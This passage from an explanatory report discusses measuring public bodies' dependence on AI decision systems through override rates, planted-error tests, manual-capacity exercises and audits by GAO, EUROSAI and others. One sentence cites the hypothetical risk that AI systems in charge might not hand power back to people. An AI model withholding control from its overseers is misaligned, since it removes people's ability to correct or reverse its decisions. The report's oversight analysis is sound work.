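Logs can provide override rates and times every month with almost no staff time. The larger tests all draw on the same limited staff hours. In the invented office, the monthly unaided claims take 900 extra hours a year, the timed test of unaided work takes 260, the seeded-error test takes 250, and the fresh decisions on 400 refusals take another 400 hours. Together they take 1,810 of these hours, but the office has only 1,200 to spare.

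The office could continue the monthly claims and run one of the three larger tests each year in rotation, averaging almost exactly 1,200 hours a year. Repeating everything annually would take another 610 hours, or about 40% of one caseworker's time. That is 2% of the office's total working time. An estimated 3,840 people a year lose a benefit to uncorrected mistakes, so an annual cycle seems worth the money.

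Some events should prompt an earlier test. The EDPS advises institutions to re-examine their oversight whenever a system is updated, because a change in its logic can make earlier staff training obsolete. Results from a seeded-error test run before the update may also be out of date. Canadian departments must review their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many clients, operate in fast-changing conditions or have a high impact level. A change of supplier, a new benefit rule or the departure of several experienced caseworkers would also be good reasons to test early.

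### Reading trends

In his RAND interview, Boudreaux argued that the trend matters more than any single measurement. He would track how often people override recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI covers.

Suppose that over three years the invented office's override rate stays at 3%, the average time per claim falls from 15 minutes to 11, and the system takes on renewals as well as new claims. Eight caseworkers used to decide claims without the system, and four of them retire. Each change has an innocent explanation, but together they mean that the system handles more of the work while caseworkers spend less time on each claim and fewer of them have experience of deciding claims without it.

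Each trend is hard to interpret on its own. A falling override rate could mean that the system has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking its output, and the catch rate helps to tell which. A rising override rate could mean better checking or a worse system. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design and should not be in service.

Sample tests are also slow to detect gradual change. With 200 seeded errors a year, the office cannot reliably distinguish two annual catch rates that differ by less than about 8 points, so a decline of 3 points a year would take about three years to show up. The count of staff who can decide claims unaided is a better early warning because it has no sampling error.

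A change of method also makes it hard to compare results over time. Ofsted tells parents not to compare its new grades with the old ones. The Government of Canada added more detailed questions to its assessment tool in June 2025, so a department whose score rose after that date may be running the same system as before. When the invented office changes a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side once, to see how much of any difference comes from the method.

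### How targets distort the results

These measures lose much of their value once someone's bonus or reputation depends on them. For example, if head office is worried by the 3% override rate and orders caseworkers to override 10% of recommendations, they might meet the quota by overriding 700 more each month at random.

Those 700 would include about 45 wrong recommendations and 655 sound ones, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 717 a month to about 1,327. The catch rate would also rise, from 25% to 30%, because even random overrides correct some errors. The damage would show only in the false-alarm rate, which would rise from 1% to 8%, so an office should never report a catch rate without the false-alarm rate.

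The other measures have similar weaknesses. Caseworkers who spent 30 minutes on each unaided claim instead of 60 would double the office's manual capacity to 52% and clear the 30-day trigger, regardless of how many claims they got wrong. Reviewers who decided every doubtful case in the office's favour might find 36 wrong refusals in the sample of 400 where a stricter team found 72, which would double the correction rate to 22% even though the office had paid no more people. In Canada, a department that scores just under 80% on mitigation has an incentive to look for one more point.

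An authority can limit the distortion by using results to start investigations rather than to reward or punish. It should report speed together with accuracy, and have people outside the unit choose the test cases and judge the answers. These steps will not address every incentive. A comment on the online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that planted errors tend to cover the failures testers expect, and that an institution may respond slowly to faults its staff have correctly identified, or avoid responding because it fears liability. The hypothetical office can check for slow or avoided responses by recording how many days pass between crossing a trigger and completing the action.

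### When dependence is worth having

An authority could be right to depend on a system that decides better than people did. The invented office has some evidence that its system does. With the system, about 7% of the office's decisions are wrong. When its caseworkers decided old claims unaided, they got 23 of 200 (11.5%) wrong and took at least four times as long. If the office gave up the system to be independent, it would probably make more mistakes and pay nearly everyone late.

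Measures of adoption cannot settle whether such dependence is good because, as the essay on disempowerment observes, they do not distinguish uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. Programmers who have AI write all their code, for example, may simply be getting more done. The essay suggests supplementing the figures with interviews and with tests of whether people are rubber-stamping. Two offices that run every claim through a system could have the same adoption figures, but staff in one might use the time saved to phone claimants while staff in the other use it to approve more files.

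The objection shows that less dependence is not always better. However, the comparison between the system and people depends on which staff are tested. The eight caseworkers who had worked without the system got 5 of 80 claims wrong, about 6%, while the twelve who joined later got 15% wrong. The first figure is uncertain because it is based on so few claims, but the system may look better than people partly because newer staff have never had to practise deciding claims without it.

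A system's accuracy today also does not ensure that anyone will notice a later failure or be able to reverse it. Noticing and reversing a failure both require people who can decide claims without the system, and people lose that ability without practice, as Bainbridge argued.

Two theoretical models suggest that better AI can make this problem worse. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises an economic model in which people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good answers, so the shared knowledge that their learning sustained declines. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does net harm, and there can be a tipping point. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how skill and delegation affect each other when people forget skills they don't use. Its model, calibrated to education,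 medicine, navigation and aviation, has a threshold beyond which dependence becomes irreversible.

Neither model uses data from a benefits office, and where any tipping point falls depends on the assumptions. Still, the models are a reason not to assume that a few years of slow decline will continue at the same rate.

The office can accept the reply without keeping 77 caseworkers on the payroll, which would almost quadruple its staff to guard against an event that may never happen. The 900 hours a year spent on unaided claims take up about 3% of its working time and preserve some ability to detect a failing system and decide urgent claims by hand. An office can reasonably accept a great deal of dependence for the sake of better decisions if it also maintains this ability.

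### Minimum participation and reversibility

Moon and Boudreaux propose two policies that would require such a reserve. Under the first, policymakers would consider setting a minimum human presence in the groups that decide high-stakes matters, with a separate minimum for each field based on its need for legitimacy and reversibility. Under the second, organisations would assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires maintaining the expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures to do it.

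A minimum would have to specify work that people do independently. Counting signatures would change nothing in the invented office, because a caseworker already signs every decision. The office might instead require that caseworkers decide at least 100 claims a month before seeing the recommendation, and that at least eight of them can decide claims unaided with 90% accuracy. The second condition is harder to meet, because the office would have to train a replacement whenever an experienced caseworker leaves.

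Boudreaux gives three reasons why a loss of human control might become permanent: the AI systems in charge might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing the systems might be too costly and complex. The first concerns a hypothetical future, but the other two could already affect an ordinary office, which can test for them.

An exercise with the recommendations switched off shows what current staff can do. Reversibility also depends on how quickly the office could rebuild the expertise it has lost. The invented office could train two recruits without the system and time how long they take to match its experienced caseworkers. If they need six months, about 44,400 claims would be waiting by the time new staff reached full skill, even if the office had unlimited money to hire them on the first day of an outage.

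## How public auditors test dependence and what they have found

The invented benefits office produced all of its own results, and its managers, unlike an outside auditor, have a stake in how those results look. In most countries the main outside auditor of public bodies is a supreme audit institution, an independent national body such as a court of audit. Inspectors general do similar work for a single ministry or agency.

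The auditor need not repeat every measurement. It is usually enough to check how the office chose its samples, decide some of the same cases again, and see whether the conclusions follow. Take the office's finding that 72 of 400 refusals were wrong. The auditor first obtains a full list of refusals from the records of letters sent, to confirm that the 400 came from all of them. Benefits specialists from outside the office then decide 120 of the files again without seeing the office's answers. They agree about all 20 of the files they took from the 72, but find that 5 of the 100 they took from the other 328 were also wrong. The corrected estimate is:

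72 + (0.05 × 328) = 88 wrong refusals in 400, or 22%

Over a year, that makes about 5,300 wrong refusals instead of 4,320, so the 480 successful appeals corrected 9% of them instead of 11%. Five files is a small number, and on this check alone the error rate could be from about 19% to 27%. But even 19% is above the office's figure of 18%, so its reviewers were probably too lenient with their own colleagues. The check took 120 hours of specialists' time.

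The other two results need different checks. The auditor checks the seeded-error test by comparing the list of planted errors with the raw log and recounting the overrides. The auditor checks manual capacity by looking at who took part. If only the eight experienced caseworkers had decided the old claims, the office would have reported a manual capacity of 26% of its normal intake instead of 21%.

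### Ranking the evidence

Auditors can rank evidence by how easily an authority could produce it if the underlying fact were not true. A manager can write a continuity plan in an afternoon. A log is harder to improve, because software records thousands of actions as they happen. Planted errors are harder still, since caseworkers who don't know which claims contain them can only catch them by checking. From weakest to strongest, the evidence in the invented office might look like this:

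| Evidence | What it shows in the invented office | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written policy | The continuity plan provides for manual processing | Whether anyone has tried it |
| Interviews | A manager believes that caseworkers read every file | Whether the manager is right |
| Questionnaires | 18 of 20 caseworkers answer that they usually open the original documents | What they do on a busy afternoon |
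| System logs | Nobody opened the documents for 3,500 of one month's claims | Whether those who did open them noticed mistakes |
| Decisions repeated on a sample | 72 of 400 refusals were wrong | Whether the office could cope without the system |
| Live tests | Caseworkers caught 50 of 200 planted errors | Errors unlike the planted ones |

The order has exceptions. A live test with ten planted errors may be worth less than a complete log, and a questionnaire is often the only practical way to compare hundreds of public bodies. An answer is also more credible when it embarrasses the person giving it. The auditor can probably believe a manager who admits that nobody has ever tried to work without the system, but needs other evidence to accept a claim that staff could manage without it.

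Weak evidence is more useful when auditors can compare it with strong evidence. The questionnaire and the log in the table are consistent, because a caseworker who opens the documents for 65% of claims can truthfully answer "usually". An auditor with only the questionnaire would have reported that nearly every caseworker checks.

### Criteria for the three questions

Auditors reach a finding by comparing what they observed with what should have happened, so they need a criterion for each question. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal bodies for Congress. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the US tax service, GAO took its criteria from federal law, White House guidance, the agency's own policies and general standards of internal control. These criteria all cover the management of AI, but none sets a limit on how dependent an agency may become.

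Without an external limit, the auditor can use the ones that the authority set for itself. For the invented office, the triggers and tolerances already supply most of what is needed:

| Question | Criterion | Evidence to request | A finding that counts as failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could the office decide claims without the system? | It can keep fewer than 5,000 claims waiting for at least 30 days | Raw timings from an exercise without the system, a list of who took part, and the notice period in the supplier's contract | The queue passes 5,000 after 19 days |
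| Do caseworkers catch wrong recommendations? | They catch at least 40%, and the office reports false alarms as well | The list of planted errors, and a log holding both the recommendation and the decision for each claim | They catch 25% |
| Can claimants get wrong results corrected? | The office corrects at least 40% of wrong refusals, and claimants can challenge every action against them | A random sample of refusals decided afresh, the appeal register and payment dates | The office corrects 11%, and nobody can appeal against a fraud hold |

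An authority could pass such an audit by choosing lenient limits. The auditor should compare the limits with legal deadlines and the harm from wrong decisions, and check when managers set them. If managers required only 20% of errors to be caught, a week after a test in which 25% were caught, the auditor should report that as a separate finding.

Many authorities will have no limits and no measurements. They also fail all three criteria, but the auditor should report the result as "not known". An office that has never planted an error to test its checks may have excellent caseworkers, so calling those checks ineffective would go beyond the evidence.

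### The main guides for auditors

In 2020 the national auditors of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, which they have since revised. It covers a model's planning, data, development and use in production, and lists risks and suggested checks for each stage. An auditor who has the data and code can rerun parts of the work and compare the resulting accuracy with the agency's reported figure.

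The guide is mainly about the model. An auditor could use it to establish that the invented office's system is right on about 92% of claims without learning that caseworkers miss three-quarters of the system's mistakes, or that the office would need 97 people to do the work by hand. Both facts are about the office and would be the same whether the model was a neural network or a points formula.

GAO's 2021 AI Accountability Framework groups its practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. OrangeSlices AI's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* summarises GAO's comparison of a Homeland Security tool for detecting personal information with 11 of these practices. The department had fully implemented four and implemented five to varying degrees. It had not implemented the other two, which were documenting where the data used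 to develop the tool came from and assessing whether those data were reliable.

A result of four out of eleven measures how well the department manages the tool, not how much would go wrong if the tool failed. The framework includes human supervision, but a department can satisfy that practice with a sound procedure. An auditor would need to plant errors to find out whether the procedure works.

The UK National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (May 2026) suggests 38 questions for audit and risk assurance committees, which advise the leaders of public bodies on risk and control. The questions cover nine areas, including strategy, data, security and the workforce. One is whether the organisation is identifying and reducing the risks of "overreliance on automation" and lost institutional knowledge. Another concerns threats to entry-level learning and long-term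 capability, which is close to Bainbridge's worry about who will be able to take over once the experienced operators have gone.

None of the questions cover whether staff could do the work if the system stopped, or whether people can have a wrong result changed. A manager can also answer yes to the question about overreliance without measuring anything. A committee would learn more by asking how many caseworkers decided claims unaided last month and how many of those claims they got wrong, or when staff last found a planted error.

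The last of the 38 questions is whether the organisation is watching for outside uses of AI that might sharply increase its workload, such as applicants using automated tools to send in more forms. A higher workload can make an office more dependent on its own software even if that software doesn't change. Suppose automated tools raised the invented office's intake by 20%, to 12,000 claims a month. Its caseworkers can decide 10,400 a month with the system, so the queue would pass the 5,000 limit in about three months even if the system kept working. If the system failed, the office would reach that limit in 15 days instead of 19.

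### Twelve countries compared

The broadest recent audit is the *Parallel Audit on AI*, published in March 2026 by EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. Israel's State Comptroller led it, and the national auditors of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland took part. The work ran from May 2024 to December 2025.

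The auditors chose nine topics by vote, including national strategy, budgets, information security, government projects and staff. They wrote more than 92 questions on these topics, with yes-or-no, numeric or free-text answers. Because the countries used different terms, the coordinators grouped the free-text answers under common headings. Some participants could not get an answer to every question.

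Every country relied on outside companies for cloud computing, including those with a national cloud, and every country reported a shortage of AI experts. Fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines for it to apply. Governments did not consistently monitor their AI projects, and the indicators they had often measured efficiency but neglected service quality, risk and model performance.

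EUROSAI recommends managing resilience and the concentration of suppliers, but the finding about cloud providers shows little about how dependent any particular service is. A ministry might keep its case files in a commercial cloud and run its decision software on its own machines, or the reverse. An auditor would have to examine each service separately and ask which files and programs staff could still open if the provider withdrew.

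The shortage of experts needs similar care in interpretation, because it concerns people who build, buy and supervise AI. A country could train thousands of data scientists while its last officials who can assess a claim from the case file retire. A lack of AI experts makes a government more reliant on suppliers, as EUROSAI points out. Losing those officials would leave it unable to work without a supplier, and the main findings do not cover that loss.

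According to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *Parallel audit of 12 countries on the implementation of artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), governments are at a rather early stage of implementing AI, and it has not yet brought significant gains in quality, speed or cost. The joint report is a little more positive and notes that many countries reported productivity improvements. The two accounts are compatible if the reported improvements were small or nobody had verified them. An early stage is also a good time to measure, because officials who still decide most cases themselves can provide a record of how long the work takes and how often they are right, which no authority can reconstruct ten years later.

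### The American tax service

GAO's audit of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran from April 2024 to March 2026. The auditors analysed four years of the agency's AI inventories, tested them for missing fields and inconsistent dates, read policies, and interviewed officials. In June 2025 the inventory listed 126 active uses, up from 10 in August 2022, and 77 of them were still in development.

Sixty-two of the entries had at least one fault. More than a quarter stated no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth did not show whether the use was active or what stage it had reached. Some entries were late. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, did not appear until June 2025. The governance team had suspended its quality reviews after losing more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors.

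The inventory omitted other tools entirely, including all the contracted AI tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases and the AI that an outside company, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the ID.me contract had not known that the company used AI. An authority that measured its dependence from this inventory would have missed the system that gave people access to their tax accounts.

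GAO and the agency also disagreed over what counts as one use. A tool first built to select tax returns for research audits now also helps two other units choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance. The agency listed all three uses in one entry, which its officials considered correct because the uses had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and carries its own risks. Separate entries are also better for measuring dependence, since the units could have different override rates, and one might be able to choose its audits by hand while another could not.

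Much of the report concerns the loss of staff in 2025. The research and analytics unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI, about 10% of its staff. The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff, although about four in five AI uses involved a contractor. Officials struggled to answer questions about their own contracts because the colleagues who knew the details had left. The agency had also begun renewing licences for only six months at a time for one platform that several AI uses depended on.

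These facts bear directly on how quickly the tax service could replace a system, but GAO collected them to judge whether the service's AI plans would succeed. GAO recommended that the service plan how to fill gaps in its AI skills, and the service agreed to this and seven other recommendations. None of the report's three objectives covered whether tax officials could do the same work without AI.

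During the year's upheaval, the agency cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it, which created something like an experiment. Staff still had another AI translation tool, but users told the auditors that they had lost some useful features, such as the ability to improve the glossary of tax terms. Translation times and error rates from before and after the cancellation would have shown how much the agency had relied on the tool, but the report contains only users' recollections.

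Another passage describes how the agency's models depend on its staff. Many of the compliance models give a risk score or recommend an audit, and an official then decides whether to pursue it. The models learn from the results of past audits. Officials warned that with fewer auditors, the agency will have fewer results and may be unable to retrain its models when tax law changes. The models would then get worse, and fewer people would be left to notice.

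IRS managers told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, an independent watchdog for the agency, that staff had completed checks on the data behind high-impact AI (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). The inspectors asked for the records in five cases. One had documents describing the tests, and four had none. Staff may well have done the checks in those four cases, but nobody else can now confirm or repeat them.

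The managers said they had not made documentation a priority. The agency also promised that by November 2026 it would complete its impact assessments for high-impact systems already in use. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) noted that the agency was using some of its AI before it had assessed the risks.

Taxpayers use the agency's chatbots heavily, but very little is known about the results. GAO reports that taxpayers held nearly 25 million sessions with the agency's chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million a year earlier. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the inspector general recommended a way of measuring the accuracy of the chat applications used in tax collection. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the inspectors consider the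 agency's performance data too unreliable to show whether the applications work.

Most of these sessions answer questions rather than make decisions, but someone would still have to help the taxpayers if the bots stopped. If one session in ten led to a five-minute call with an official, the 2.5 million calls would take about 208,000 hours, or 1,600 months of work for one person. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption. The agency could measure the actual rate by switching off a bot for a random sample of callers for a few days and counting how many asked for a person.

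### Ten uses in the Pentagon

In October 2026 GAO published a second report, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, on how the US Department of Defense applies its principles for responsible AI. The department had 378 reported uses of AI, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO chose ten parts of the department and surveyed each about one use. The examples included automatic target recognition, which is very different from a benefits decision, but GAO's questions would suit almost any authority.

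EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the main answers, which date from the summer of 2025. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Six offices had identified operational risks and four had not. In four cases, respondents said no requirements for the system matched the department's own principles.

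The three "did not know" answers are the most useful result, because those respondents were admitting a gap in the oversight of a system that their own office is developing or using. Respondents who expected monitoring were describing a plan, and may have been repeating the policy. GAO cautioned that the ten cases cannot represent the department. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

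The office meant to supervise all this had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A council set up to settle shared problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and in April 2026 the department's records listed 29 of its 64 planned lines of work as unfinished. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

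Auditors can easily verify that a post is vacant, and an authority can't easily explain the vacancy away, so these are firm findings about capacity. They are weaker evidence about the systems, because a field unit may check its tools carefully without help from headquarters, and a fully staffed headquarters may never check any tools.

### Audits closer to individual systems

Dutch auditors have examined particular systems more closely than most auditors have. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. It tested each against basic requirements for governance, data and the model, privacy, and IT security. Three met them all. The police had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. The national office for identity data could not independently verify the outsourced algorithm that judges whether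 passport photographs are good enough.

The passport case is relevant to two of the questions, because an office that cannot verify an algorithm cannot tell when to override it and will struggle to specify a replacement. But the Court was testing whether the proper controls existed, and an organisation could meet every requirement and still have nobody left who can do the work by hand.

In 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only about 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. The Court covered far more systems in this second audit than in its first but learned less about each, a trade-off that any auditor with a fixed budget faces.

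In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions, including those on parental benefit, income tax and permits for learner drivers. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient but that they did too little to control and follow up the results. The systems mostly applied written rules. Partly because the audit was not limited to AI, it covered what happens after a decision, which audits of AI rarely examine.

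The Australian National Audit Office reported in 2025 that the country's tax office had only partly effective arrangements for governing AI. The tax office had 43 models in production in May 2024 and had not completed a data ethics assessment for about three-quarters of them. Norway's national auditor published a performance audit of AI across its central government in 2024. Both audits dealt mainly with preparation and governance, so they are closer to the EUROSAI audit than to the Dutch test of nine algorithms.

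### What the audits asked and what they tested

Sorting the 2026 audits by question makes the gap visible:

| Audit | Could the work continue without the system? | Do officials catch its errors? | Can people get wrong results corrected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUROSAI, 12 countries | Asked about suppliers and AI experts | Asked whether governments monitor projects | No main finding |
| GAO, tax service | Recorded lost staff and contracts, but did not test the work | Described officials' reviews without measuring them | Outside its objectives |
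| Inspector general, tax service | No finding reported | Looked for records of data checks, not of officials' checks | No finding reported |
| GAO, Pentagon | Asked whether offices had identified operational risks | Asked whether monitoring would take place | No main finding |

GAO tested the tax service's inventory by looking for tools that should have been in it, and the inspector general tested managers' assurances by asking for the documents. Both auditors found faults that a questionnaire would have missed. But they were testing records about the systems. No audit in the table includes a count of missed errors, a timed exercise without the system or a fresh decision on a sample of cases.

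Auditors of a new subject usually begin with strategies and inventories, because they cannot choose systems to examine until they know which exist. In GAO's earlier review of federal inventories, 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Parliaments also tend to ask whether a government is ready for AI and whether the money is well spent. A government's readiness does not show how dependent it is. Some of the twelve countries may be unready but hardly dependent, while a government with a strategy, a budget and a full team of experts can be unable to pay a single benefit without its software.

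### Records and access that auditors need

A stronger audit needs records that many authorities do not keep. For each case, the log should record the system's version, its output, the official's decision and the time of each. It should also show which documents the official opened. Without the version, an auditor cannot tell whether a rise in errors followed an update.

Offices also have to keep their records for a long time. The first successful appeal that exposes a fault may come a year or more after the first wrong decision, and wrong decisions can continue after the appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept raising debts for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member held its method unlawful. An office that deletes its logs after twelve months might correct the fault but be unable to find most of the people it harmed.

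Some of the evidence belongs to suppliers. A national auditor usually has a legal right to a public body's documents, but this may not extend to a company's computers. The public body can solve this with a contract that gives auditors access to logs and old versions of the system, and the right to run test cases. These terms are much easier to get before signing than afterwards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect lessons from their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, and those lessons should include terms for audit access.

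No one can ask for access until someone knows that a contract involves AI. The tax service had not searched its thousands of existing contract documents for AI. Procurement officials objected that keyword searches might miss a lot, since contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. GAO replied that the agency could work with its AI team to choose better search terms, and that the agency already owned contract software whose AI features could search the full text.

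An auditor who designs and runs a live test takes over part of the management of the service, and may later have to audit the consequences. The two roles stay more separate if the authority runs the test while the auditor holds the list of planted errors, watches, and counts the results. The auditor can also choose the date of an exercise in which the service runs without the system, so the authority cannot prepare for it.

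Such an audit needs people who know benefits law, because they must decide 120 benefit claims again. An audit office could borrow them from another region or hire retired caseworkers, provided they have not spent their careers confirming the same system's recommendations. Testing a model takes different skills, and national auditors will certainly need the ones EUROSAI's leaders want them to acquire for examining how governments design and deploy AI.

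Auditors may already have an opportunity to test dependence when they check efficiency gains. In *The NAO's AI Strategy*, the National Audit Office promises independent assurance over the use of AI in British public bodies. Its head has said that the NAO will update its work on AI use cases and on whether the expected gains in efficiency and service quality are appearing, according to Global Government Forum's *NAO boss calls for 'step change' in financial management*. To measure an efficiency gain, auditors need to know how long a case takes with and without the system. In the invented office those figures are 15 and 60 minutes. An auditor who timed today's caseworkers without the system, instead of accepting the old figure, would find that the newer ones need 90 minutes, so both the saving and the office's dependence would look larger than the office had claimed.
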